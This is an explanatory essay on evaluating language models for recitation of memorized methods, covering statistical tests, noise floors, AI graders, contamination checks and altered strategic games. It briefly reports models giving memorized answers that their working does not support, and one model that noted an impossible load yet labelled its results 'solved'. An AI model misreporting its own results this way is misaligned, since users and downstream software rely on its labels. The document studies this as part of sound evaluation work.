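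Sixteen set-ups of open models, some with thinking on and some off, lost between 13 and 57 points when the standard formula stopped working. Between 32% and 69% of their wrong answers were within 2% of the value that the old formula gives. Arithmetic slips are unlikely to produce such close matches, so the models were evidently using the old formula. It is less clear why. Warning the models that they needed a different formula recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points, while stating the correct formula closed most of the gap. Many models could apply the right formula but did not produce it themselves, even when told that they needed one.

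Ran and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, with thinking off, whether the standard formula held. It said no for 32% of the problems where the formula failed and 6% of those where it held. But its wrong answers matched the formula's result about as often when it had rejected the formula (53%) as when it had accepted it (52%). Asking a model whether a method fits is therefore a poor substitute for checking which method it uses. Recitation, as defined here, means failing to check whether the method fits. A model that finds the method doesn't fit but uses it anyway has a different fault, although the user gets the same wrong answer.

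With thinking on, the strongest models almost stopped making these mistakes. On a separate set of 46 altered textbook problems, turning thinking on raised GPT-5.5's score from 78.3% to 98.6% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 56.5% to 97.1%. Both then did better on the altered problems than on the unaltered ones. Longer thinking also helped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but it helped more on the unaltered problems, where the usual method still worked. Its score rose from 27.2% to 54.4% on those and from 8.8% to 28.9% on 38 of the altered problems.

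Training can widen the same gap between getting answers right and identifying when a method applies. Ran and colleagues trained two small models by rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy rose on the processes the models learned to handle, but the models became worse at identifying when the standard formula was valid, by about 10 points in one case and 15 in the other.

The near-perfect scores with thinking on come from problems with a definite numerical answer, which strategic advice rarely has. Medical diagnosis is somewhat closer to strategic advice because doctors must weigh conflicting evidence. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on cases that resemble a familiar disease but contain subtle evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the familiar diagnosis in 60.9% of these cases, a higher rate than less capable models, and model size had no meaningful relation to resisting the error. The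 paper's explanation is that larger models learn the usual associations so well that they become overconfident in their first impression. Newer models may do better, as they have in physics. But if the explanation is right, a model that knows more about arms races and treaties could be more likely to give the standard advice when one stated fact rules it out.

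## Scoring the answers and separating real drops from noise

The leading models of 2026 get many problems right in both the original and the edited version, so their scores may drop by only a few points. A drop that small can easily come from chance or from the grading method.

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 problems, each in its original form and in one edited version, with these results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
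|---|---|---|
| Original right | 80 | 10 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 6 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. The 86 problems with the same result in both versions contribute nothing to the drop. It rests on the other 14, the *discordant pairs*, of which ten got worse and four got better. If the edit had no effect, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to four, in either direction, would be

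$$p = 2\sum_{k=10}^{14}\binom{14}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{14} = \frac{2942}{16384} \approx 0.18.$$

That is well above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The calculation is the exact form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to check whether making a model cheaper to run has harmed its performance. That version looks only for a decline, which would halve the figure here to 0.09. A tester can do the same if the written prediction was that accuracy would fall.

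Statistical significance depends on how evenly the discordant pairs split as well as how many there are. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with only nine discordant pairs out of 20, but they split eight to one, so $p$ is about 0.04.

With 500 problems and the same proportions, the split would be 50 to 20 and $p$ would be below 0.001, although the drop would still be 6 points. The result from 100 problems therefore doesn't show that the edit was harmless. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1 point to a drop of 13. The tester would need about 300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point drop. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends doing such calculations when planning a test.

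A tester who compared the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of problems would throw away information. The standard error of the drop, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points},$$

while the paired calculation gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14 - 0.06^2}{100}} \approx 3.7 \text{ points}.$$

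Pairing helps because a problem that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other.

### Measuring the noise floor

A model often gives different answers to the same question because it picks each word partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Kübler and colleagues note that even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most probable word, tiny rounding errors can make the answer depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is handling.

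To measure noise, the tester should ask the unchanged questions again and compare the two runs as if the second contained variants. The differences are the *noise floor*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test because the true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise.

Suppose 12 of the 100 original problems switch between right and wrong on the second run. Then most of the 14 switches after the edit probably have nothing to do with the edit. McNemar's test allows for this, since random switches go both ways. But a measure that counts every changed answer, such as the $\delta$ that Stolfo and colleagues used, includes the random changes, so the tester needs to compare it with the noise floor before attributing the changes to the edit.

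A noise floor is also needed when a tester keeps only the original problems that the model solved. If the model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, it will fail about a fifth of the kept problems on a second attempt even without an edit. On the variants, those failures would look like the result of the edit. The fair comparison is between the variants and a fresh run of the kept originals.

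Repeated attempts can also make the scores more precise. Miller suggests asking each question several times and using the share of correct answers as its score. In his example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two attempts reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is the score on question $x$ in attempt $\epsilon$, then

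$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}.$$

Rerunning the same questions measures only the prediction noise. A model that always repeated its answers would have a noise floor of zero, but a 6-point drop in its score could still be due to which 100 problems the tester happened to choose.

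Wang shows that two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. Miller points out that on a true-or-false question, it would make a model that is right 60% of the time always right, and one that is right 40% of the time always wrong. The answers would look stable, but the scores would vary more from question to question.

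### Several variants of one problem

The larger test above needs 500 different source problems. If the tester instead wrote five variants of each of the original 100, and the model got the same result on all five variants of each problem, the counts would again be 50 and 20. But they would provide no more evidence than the original ten and four, and the correct $p$ would still be 0.18.

Usually the results within a group agree only in part. If there are $n$ questions in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, the questions are worth about

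$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A thousand questions from 20 templates, with 50 variants each and a correlation of 0.3, are worth about 64.

The correction can be large. DROP, the reading and arithmetic test mentioned earlier, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for questions sharing a passage, the standard error was three times as large as the usual formula gave. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and kept them together when estimating the uncertainty. Długosz and colleagues did the same with the copies of each GSM-Symbolic template.

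### Counting whole families

The *family score* is the share of problem families in which the model answers every version correctly. Unlike average accuracy, it depends on whether the model's errors fall on the same problems or on different ones. In the example, each family has two versions, the average accuracy is 87% and the family score is 80%. With the same accuracy on each version, the family score could have ranged from 74%, if the model never failed both versions of a problem, to 84%, if it failed the variant of every problem whose original it got wrong.

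A family of variants with surface edits and premise edits tests both invariance and sensitivity, so a model can't pass by always keeping its answer or always changing it.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) reordered or replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. MedLlama3 scored close to GPT-4o on ordinary accuracy, but its score fell by more than half when adjusted for inconsistency.

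The family score also falls as families get larger. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it gets four in a row right

$$0.97^4 \approx 88.5\%$$

of the time, and ten in a row only 74% of the time. Family scores are therefore comparable only between families of the same size. If all the errors instead fell in the same 3% of families, the score would stay at 97% whatever the size.

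Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind test of reliability from November 2026, uses a stricter version of this score. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly across repeated attempts. The top five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. All five scored 100% when success within four attempts was enough, so they were able to do the tasks but did not do them every time.

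The average of 85.8% is close to the 88.5% calculated above, but the two are not equivalent because the exam also requires success on repeated attempts. If passing a family takes four correct answers to each of four questions, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass only $0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$ of families. The much higher actual scores would then mean that the errors are concentrated in a minority of families.

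Most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

This inconsistency is a reason to measure the noise floor even for the best models, but it is not evidence of recitation. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, so the models are unlikely to have stored the answers.

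How the researchers selected the questions also limits what the scores show about everyday use. They used a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers found the failure absurd. The exam may therefore be particularly hard for those five models.

### Grading answers written in words

A program can check a numerical answer such as 15 cents, but an explanation or a recommendation needs a grader, and the grading rules can change the result. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 recent models on engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the main problems, the stated load or speed was beyond the point of collapse, so the model should have reported that it could not solve the problem.

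Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams, though many of its replies stated that the load exceeded the limit and then gave a full set of results labelled "solved". A grader who reads the text might give credit for noticing the problem, but software that reads only the label would pass the impossible design along. Yang and Wang counted these replies as failures and recorded the content of the text separately.

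Graders also need a rule for scoring missing answers. Gemini 4 Argon rejected three of the impossible beams, accepted two and returned no answer for the other 15, mostly because it ran out of time. Its score is 15% if the missing answers count as failures, as they did in this experiment, and 60% if the grader leaves them out. Webb and colleagues used a third rule with the version of GPT-4 that could run code: when it gave no definite answer to a letter puzzle, they asked again until it did.

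Grading should be blind where possible. The grader needs to see the question but should not know which model answered it, which version is the original or what the tester predicted. Otherwise, a grader who expects recitation may see it in an ambiguous reply.

A second marker should then score a sample of the answers independently. Yang and Wang used a fixed set of rules to classify what the replies said about the limit, and had an AI model from another family classify 94 of them blind. The two classifications matched for 83 replies. But Yang and Wang had set a minimum of 85% agreement in advance for each of two categories, and in one category only 32 of 38 replies matched (84%). They therefore describe the check as only partial support, which is more credible than lowering the threshold afterwards.

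Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all the answers are right. Two graders who each marked a random 90% of answers as correct would agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o acted as the grader and agreed with one human on 90.2% of answers, with a kappa of 0.81. If 82% agreement had been expected by chance, the same 90.2% would have given a kappa of only 0.46.

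Using an AI judge also calls for a correction to the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends comparing the judge with human graders on a sample of answers to estimate two rates: the share of correct answers it accepts, $q_1$, and the share of wrong answers it rejects, $q_0$. If the judge reports that a share $p$ of all answers is correct, the true share is about

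$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For $q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_0 = 0.80$, reported scores of 90% and 84% become 93.3% and 85.3% after correction, so the drop grows from 6 points to 8. Constant error rates therefore preserve the direction of the reported drop but shrink it, which means Kaplan's argument that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same on both sides is only partly true.

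A judge's biases may differ between the originals and the variants. A judge that has seen the original puzzle may accept its famous solution as an answer to the variant, which would hide the failure the tester is looking for. If the judge above rejected only half of the wrong answers to the variants, a model with a true accuracy of 60% on them would appear to score 77%, rather than the 65% expected at the judge's usual error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a small remaining bias can reverse the apparent direction of a close comparison. The tester should therefore give the judge an answer key for each version and check the judge's grades against those of human graders, separately for originals and variants.

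The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem, because it narrows the error bars around a result that may depend on one judge.

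Finally, an answer can differ from the key and still be valid. In the letter puzzle where *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, the expected answer for *i j k l* is *i j k m*, but *i j k e* follows the rule "replace the last letter with *e*", which also fits the example. Lewis and Mitchell examined samples of wrong answers and found that 39% of people's errors followed some alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Webb and colleagues put the figure at 46% for GPT-4 with code. If Lewis and Mitchell's samples are representative, accepting such answers would raise people's average in their experiment from about 75% to 85% and GPT-4's from about 45% to 57%, narrowing the gap only from about 30 points to 28.

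## Checking whether memory caused the failure

Even when repeated runs and careful grading confirm that a model does worse on the variants, a tester needs other evidence to show that memory is the cause. Some of this evidence is indirect and takes little effort to gather, such as results on a new test of the same difficulty. The strongest evidence requires control over the model's training.

### A new test of the same difficulty

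*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, and the researchers initially kept them private. The researchers also matched GSM8K's number of solution steps and size of answers, a precaution that GSM-Symbolic lacked. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so if a model scores lower on GSM1k, harder problems are unlikely to be the reason.

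The revised version of the paper reports a largest drop of 8%. An early version reported drops of up to 13%, and Scale's summary page still gives that figure. Almost all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

To test whether memory was responsible, Zhang and colleagues calculated how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test problems. For a text with $c$ characters, made up of word pieces $x_i$, the measure is

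$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Models that gave the old problems a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on the new ones. The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, while the main text gives it as the correlation itself. Even if the abstract is right, 64% of the variation is unexplained.

Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL is an exception because it had one of the largest drops in score but gave the old problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models are also exceptions. They gave the old problems a high probability, and their training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. A developer can also inflate a GSM8K score without leaking any test problems, by training on similar problems or by choosing whichever version of a model scores best. So even a gap between the old test and a well-matched new one is weak evidence that the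 model stored particular answers.

### Completing a truncated question

A more direct check is to give the model the first part of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. If it can, it has probably memorized the question, because the rest of a question, unlike its answer, usually can't be worked out by reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues used this kind of check on their riddles.

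In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Given the words "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, continued with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?" and correctly answered 7. Given the first 60% of each problem, the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

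The comparisons with another model and a newer test are essential because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, even Llama completed the remaining text exactly for 17.8% of them.

A model that can't complete the text may still have memorized the problem, since its training data may have contained it in other words. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing roughly halved the success of such a completion check on MATH problems. They instead make the model answer immediately, without writing any reasoning, and compare its accuracy on the original problems with its accuracy on reworded versions that use new numbers of similar size. A large gap suggests that the model memorized answers to the originals. If the model could write out its reasoning, it might solve both versions, which would hide the memorization.

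### Gains from random rewards

The Qwen result mattered because Rulin Shao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when rewards were assigned at random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with accurate ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain had to come from something the model already had.

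Mingqi Wu and colleagues considered whether stored answers or general mathematical skill explained why random rewards improved MATH-500 scores. If skill was responsible, random rewards should also help on problems the model could not have seen. They tested this with randomly generated long arithmetic expressions and found that only accurate rewards produced steady gains, so they concluded that the MATH-500 gains came mainly from contamination. But calculating long decimals is quite different from solving competition problems, so their test changed the type of task as well as whether the model could have seen the problems.

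Later experiments cast doubt on contamination as the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in models from the Llama and QwQ families. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains even on newly generated word problems. In one experiment, they trained the same version of OLMo-2, an open model, 16 times with random rewards. The best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

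In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random strings of tokens. The score in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, but it barely improved without that instruction. Such training seems able to bring out skills that a model has but rarely uses. Qwen's memory of MATH-500 is well established, but it is therefore still unclear how much that memory contributed to the gains.

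Changing the model itself gives more direct evidence that memory plays a causal role. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) located parts of the Qwen network that seemed to retrieve stored answers after this training. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening those parts. An outside tester can do this only with a model whose weights are public.

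### Training on known puzzles

The surest way to know what a model has seen is to choose its training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." Ben can't be telling the truth, because then Ann would be a knight who had lied. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," then Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight.

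Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two people to eight, and then changed one statement in each puzzle to give it a new solution. Their memorization score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}),$$

where Acc is the accuracy on the original puzzles and CR is the share of those solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 originals and 50 of those 90 in both versions, the score is $0.90 \times (1 - 50/90) = 0.40$. This equals the accuracy on the originals minus the family score.

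Random failures alone can raise this score, so Xie and colleagues also calculated it for puzzles outside the training set, where it was generally lower. It reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles, which is strong evidence of memorization.

But the same training taught the models to solve new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than those they had trained on. In the most striking case, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none before training.

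During training, the memorization score rose even as the models became more consistent on the puzzles they had solved. This can happen because the score is the share of original puzzles a model solves multiplied by the share of those whose changed version it fails. Suppose a model starts by solving 20% of the originals and fails the changed version of 90% of those, for a score of 0.18. If it later solves all the originals and fails half of the changed versions, its score rises to 0.50, even though it now solves both versions of half the puzzles instead of 2%.

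A single model can solve one puzzle from memory and the next by reasoning, and practice on many examples can improve both abilities. The GSM1k results are consistent with this, since Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points but it still solved over half of the new problems.

Memorizing problems doesn't always teach a model to solve them, however. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test. Accuracy on the test rose sharply at around 100 copies, but fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. These models had at most 344 million parameters, against 8 billion for Llama3-8B. They also saw exact copies of a fixed set of varied problems, whereas Xie and colleagues' models practised one kind of puzzle.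 Either difference might explain why only Xie and colleagues' models learned a usable method.

Even when researchers fully control the training data, they can't easily tell which individual puzzles a model has solved from memory. Xie and colleagues tried to predict this from the text of the puzzles and the models' responses. Their predictions scored between 0.63 and 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

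### What the written reasoning reveals

Sometimes a model's working shows that it remembered the answer. In its November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic published the model's answer to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task was to find a probability as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator and denominator. The model mistakenly subtracted the empty set twice, which gave the fraction 27903/32768. It then wrote that 27903 + 32768 = 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem, since the right fraction is 109/128.

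Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization, and a search of the training data found rephrased AIME questions and official solutions that its filters had missed. The search makes the case for memorization much stronger than the working alone, but usually only a developer can search the training data.

Steps left over from the original problem are another clue that memory caused the failure. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) asked models about a different quantity in the same word problem and found that their working still contained calculations carried over from the original question.

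But bad working doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer. The same paper trained models on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid derivation, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training. They may have done useful computation that didn't appear in the text. A model can also recite good working, so good working doesn't rule out recall.

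Researchers can change a model's written reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a mistake into a correct chain of reasoning and made the model continue from there. On GSM8K's easy problems, Gemma-2-9B silently ignored the mistake and reached the right answer 94.5% of the time. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the mistake to a wrong answer 40.9% of the time. Written reasoning therefore seems to guide the answer more when the problem is hard for the model. On an easy problem, the model may have redone the sum, so ignoring the mistake isn't evidence that it remembered the answer.

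In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted whole arguments for a wrong answer into the reasoning of 12 open models. They judged 49.7% of the results unfaithful, usually because the reasoning and the final answer supported different conclusions. The problem was worst in mathematics and programming. Their standard is demanding, since a model also fails if it ignores a bad argument without saying so and answers correctly.

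A third approach is closest to a variant test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a second model read the first model's reasoning on one question and predict the first model's answer to a changed version. If the reasoning reflects what drove the answer, it should help with the prediction. They then trained models to write reasoning that did help. When the change removed a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, a combined measure of detecting the hint's influence and avoiding false alarms rose by 35 points. For more general changes, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer.

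A tester can apply the same idea without any training by reading the model's working on the original question, writing down a prediction for the variant, and then running the variant. If the working on Maya's muffins explains that the price is per box, the tester can predict that the model will adjust its answer when the price becomes per muffin. An answer of \$20 to the changed question would show that the explanation was a poor guide to the model's behavior.

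### Attributing a failure

That \$20 could still have several causes. The following steps help to separate them:

1. Run the original and the variant several times. If the model usually gets the variant right, treat the wrong answer as an occasional slip.
2. Have a person solve the variant from scratch, then ask the model a comprehension check, such as what one muffin costs. If it doesn't know, it may simply have misread the question.
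3. Write a fresh problem that needs the same solution but doesn't resemble the original. If the model can't work out the income from 24 muffins at \$5 each, the variant is too hard for it, and memory isn't needed to explain the failure.
4. Change the numbers so that different kinds of recitation give different answers. If Lena packs 48 scones in boxes of 4 but sells each scone for \$7, she earns \$336. An answer of \$84 suggests the old method, and \$20 suggests the stored answer to Maya's original problem.
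5. If the stored answer keeps appearing, check whether the model can complete the original question from its first half, and compare the result with a newer question. Skip this step for a recited method, which the model could have learned from other problems.
6. Attribute the failure to recitation only if the first three steps have made the other explanations unlikely and the wrong answers match the prediction. Otherwise, record the cause as unknown, even if the model's working seems to explain it.

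## Strategic games with altered payoffs and labels

Strategic games are closer than mathematics problems to the decisions people want advice on. The best choice in a game can depend on what someone else does, as it does for a government considering a slowdown. But the rules specify the payoffs, so a tester can still work out the right answer.

In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or confess. A *payoff matrix* gives the points for every combination of choices, here with your points first and the other suspect's second:

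| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You confess | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Confessing earns you 5 points instead of 3 if the other suspect stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other confesses. Confessing is therefore a *dominant action*, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to confess, although both would do better if both stayed silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confessing "defecting".

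### An altered prisoner's dilemma

A variant adds one sentence to the story: the suspects' gang punishes anyone who confesses, which lowers that person's payoff by 3 points. Confessing now earns 2 points if the other suspect stays silent and −2 if the other confesses, while silence still earns 3 and 0 in those two cases. The story still reads like a prisoner's dilemma, but silence is now the dominant action.

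The penalty makes silence dominant because it lowers both payoffs for confessing. Changing only the 5 to a 2 would make silence better against a silent partner but leave confessing better against one who confesses, so neither action would be dominant. Confessing remains dominant if the penalty is below 1 point, and silence becomes dominant if it is above 2 points. Between 1 and 2 points, each suspect does best by doing the opposite of the other.

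The two versions together separate three kinds of player:

| Player | Original | With the 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Recites "confess" | Confess | Confess |
| Always cooperates | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Works out its own best choice | Confess | Stay silent |

The prompt should state that each player cares only about their own points. Otherwise, silence in the original game might reflect concern for the other suspect rather than a mistake.

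*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a test that makes cooperation dominant in a repeated dilemma and alters other famous games in similar ways. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some points, and both players normally get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting. An offer of 37 is a good test because people usually accept it in the ordinary game, but rejecting it earns the responder more points in the altered one. The test also includes versions with a new story and the old payoffs, and separately measures whether the model can name the game.

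### Payoffs against story

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, combined four games with five stories, such as a summit between heads of state or a talk between friends. Each model played each combination 300 times. The games use the same four payoffs in different places:

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | Dominant action |
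|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | None |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | None |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |

GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the story than on the payoffs, and it often defected even in Prisoner's Delight. In one explanation, it wrote that 2 points was more than 3. LLaMa-2 distinguished the games better, but the story also strongly affected its choices.

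GPT-4's choices depended mainly on the payoffs, and it cooperated every time in Prisoner's Delight, so it wasn't just reciting "defect". When asked to explain its choices, it tended to describe every game as a prisoner's dilemma, yet it still cooperated in games where that made sense. A model's naming the wrong game is therefore weak evidence that it will give the stock answer to the game it named.

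But GPT-4 may not have been looking for a dominant action either. Outside the story about friends, it mostly defected in the first two games and cooperated in the last two, as a player would by choosing whichever action could earn the 10. Games with a dominant action can't distinguish this shortcut from a search for dominance, because the dominant action is always the one that can earn the player's highest payoff. A tester could instead give the model the Stag Hunt payoffs and its opponent the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. The opponent will defect, so the model should also defect and earn 3 instead of 2, but a model using the shortcut would cooperate.

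Later models also seem to have more trouble when they must work out what the opponent will do. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on all 144 basic types of two-by-two game. Every model played closest to equilibrium when both players had a dominant action, and further from it as the games required more reasoning.

GPT-4 cooperated in the story about friends whatever the payoffs. Lorè and Heydari treat such differences as framing effects, since the same incentives should lead to the same behavior. But GPT-4's explanation for cooperating in the dilemma was that the friendship mattered more than the points. As with the burnt muffins, a detail the tester considers irrelevant may change what a sensible person would do.

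### Labels and units

Renaming a game's actions, reordering them or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should never affect a choice. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that open models consistently favoured particular action letters. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models changed how often they cooperated when only the scale of the payoffs changed, and that the size of the effect depended on the prompt's language.

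Many experimenters now present each game both with and without its labels and order swapped, then average the results. This stops a preference for "A" from looking like a preference for cooperation, but a model that always answers "A" would appear to cooperate half the time. A family score avoids this by requiring the model to choose the same underlying action in every version.

The label can also reveal the answer. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its prompt for the prisoner's dilemma stated the equilibrium. For its random games, it randomly assigned the names "Circle" and "Square" to the actions.

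### Games that call for a mixture

In some games, any predictable choice is a mistake, so the equilibrium is a *mixed strategy*, which gives each action a probability. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each probability is one third.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used a version in which a win earns 3 points to the loser's 1 and a tie earns each player 2, except that rock beats scissors by 4 to 0. At equilibrium, a player picks rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against this mixture, all three actions earn the same:

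$$\text{rock: } \tfrac14(2)+\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac14(4)=2,$$
$$\text{paper: } \tfrac14(3)+\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac14(1)=2,$$
$$\text{scissors: } \tfrac14(0)+\tfrac12(3)+\tfrac14(2)=2.$$

Six models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, each chose rock, paper and scissors close to a third of the time. An opponent could have exploited this by always playing rock, which would earn $7/3$ points a round on average. The even split looks like recitation of the usual answer, but people also chose the three actions about equally often. The sample prompt states only that a win is worth more than a tie and a tie more than a loss. The models had to discover the extra value of rock from earlier rounds, so they may have failed to learn the payoffs rather than failed to use them.

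*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests six models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Raising the first player's prize for two heads should not change that player's equilibrium mixture of half heads and half tails, because the mixture depends only on the other player's payoffs. All six models changed their mixture, even when they reasoned first. Recitation can't explain this failure, because a model that recited "half and half" would have passed.

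### Anonymous payoff matrices

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, removed the names and stories from the games. Their main model, the small open Qwen3.5-9B, played famous games perfectly. They then gave it random payoff matrices for zero-sum games and asked for both players' mixed strategies.

If $A$ contains the first player's payoffs, and $p$ and $q$ are the two mixed strategies, the *exploitability* of the answer is

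$$\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j.$$

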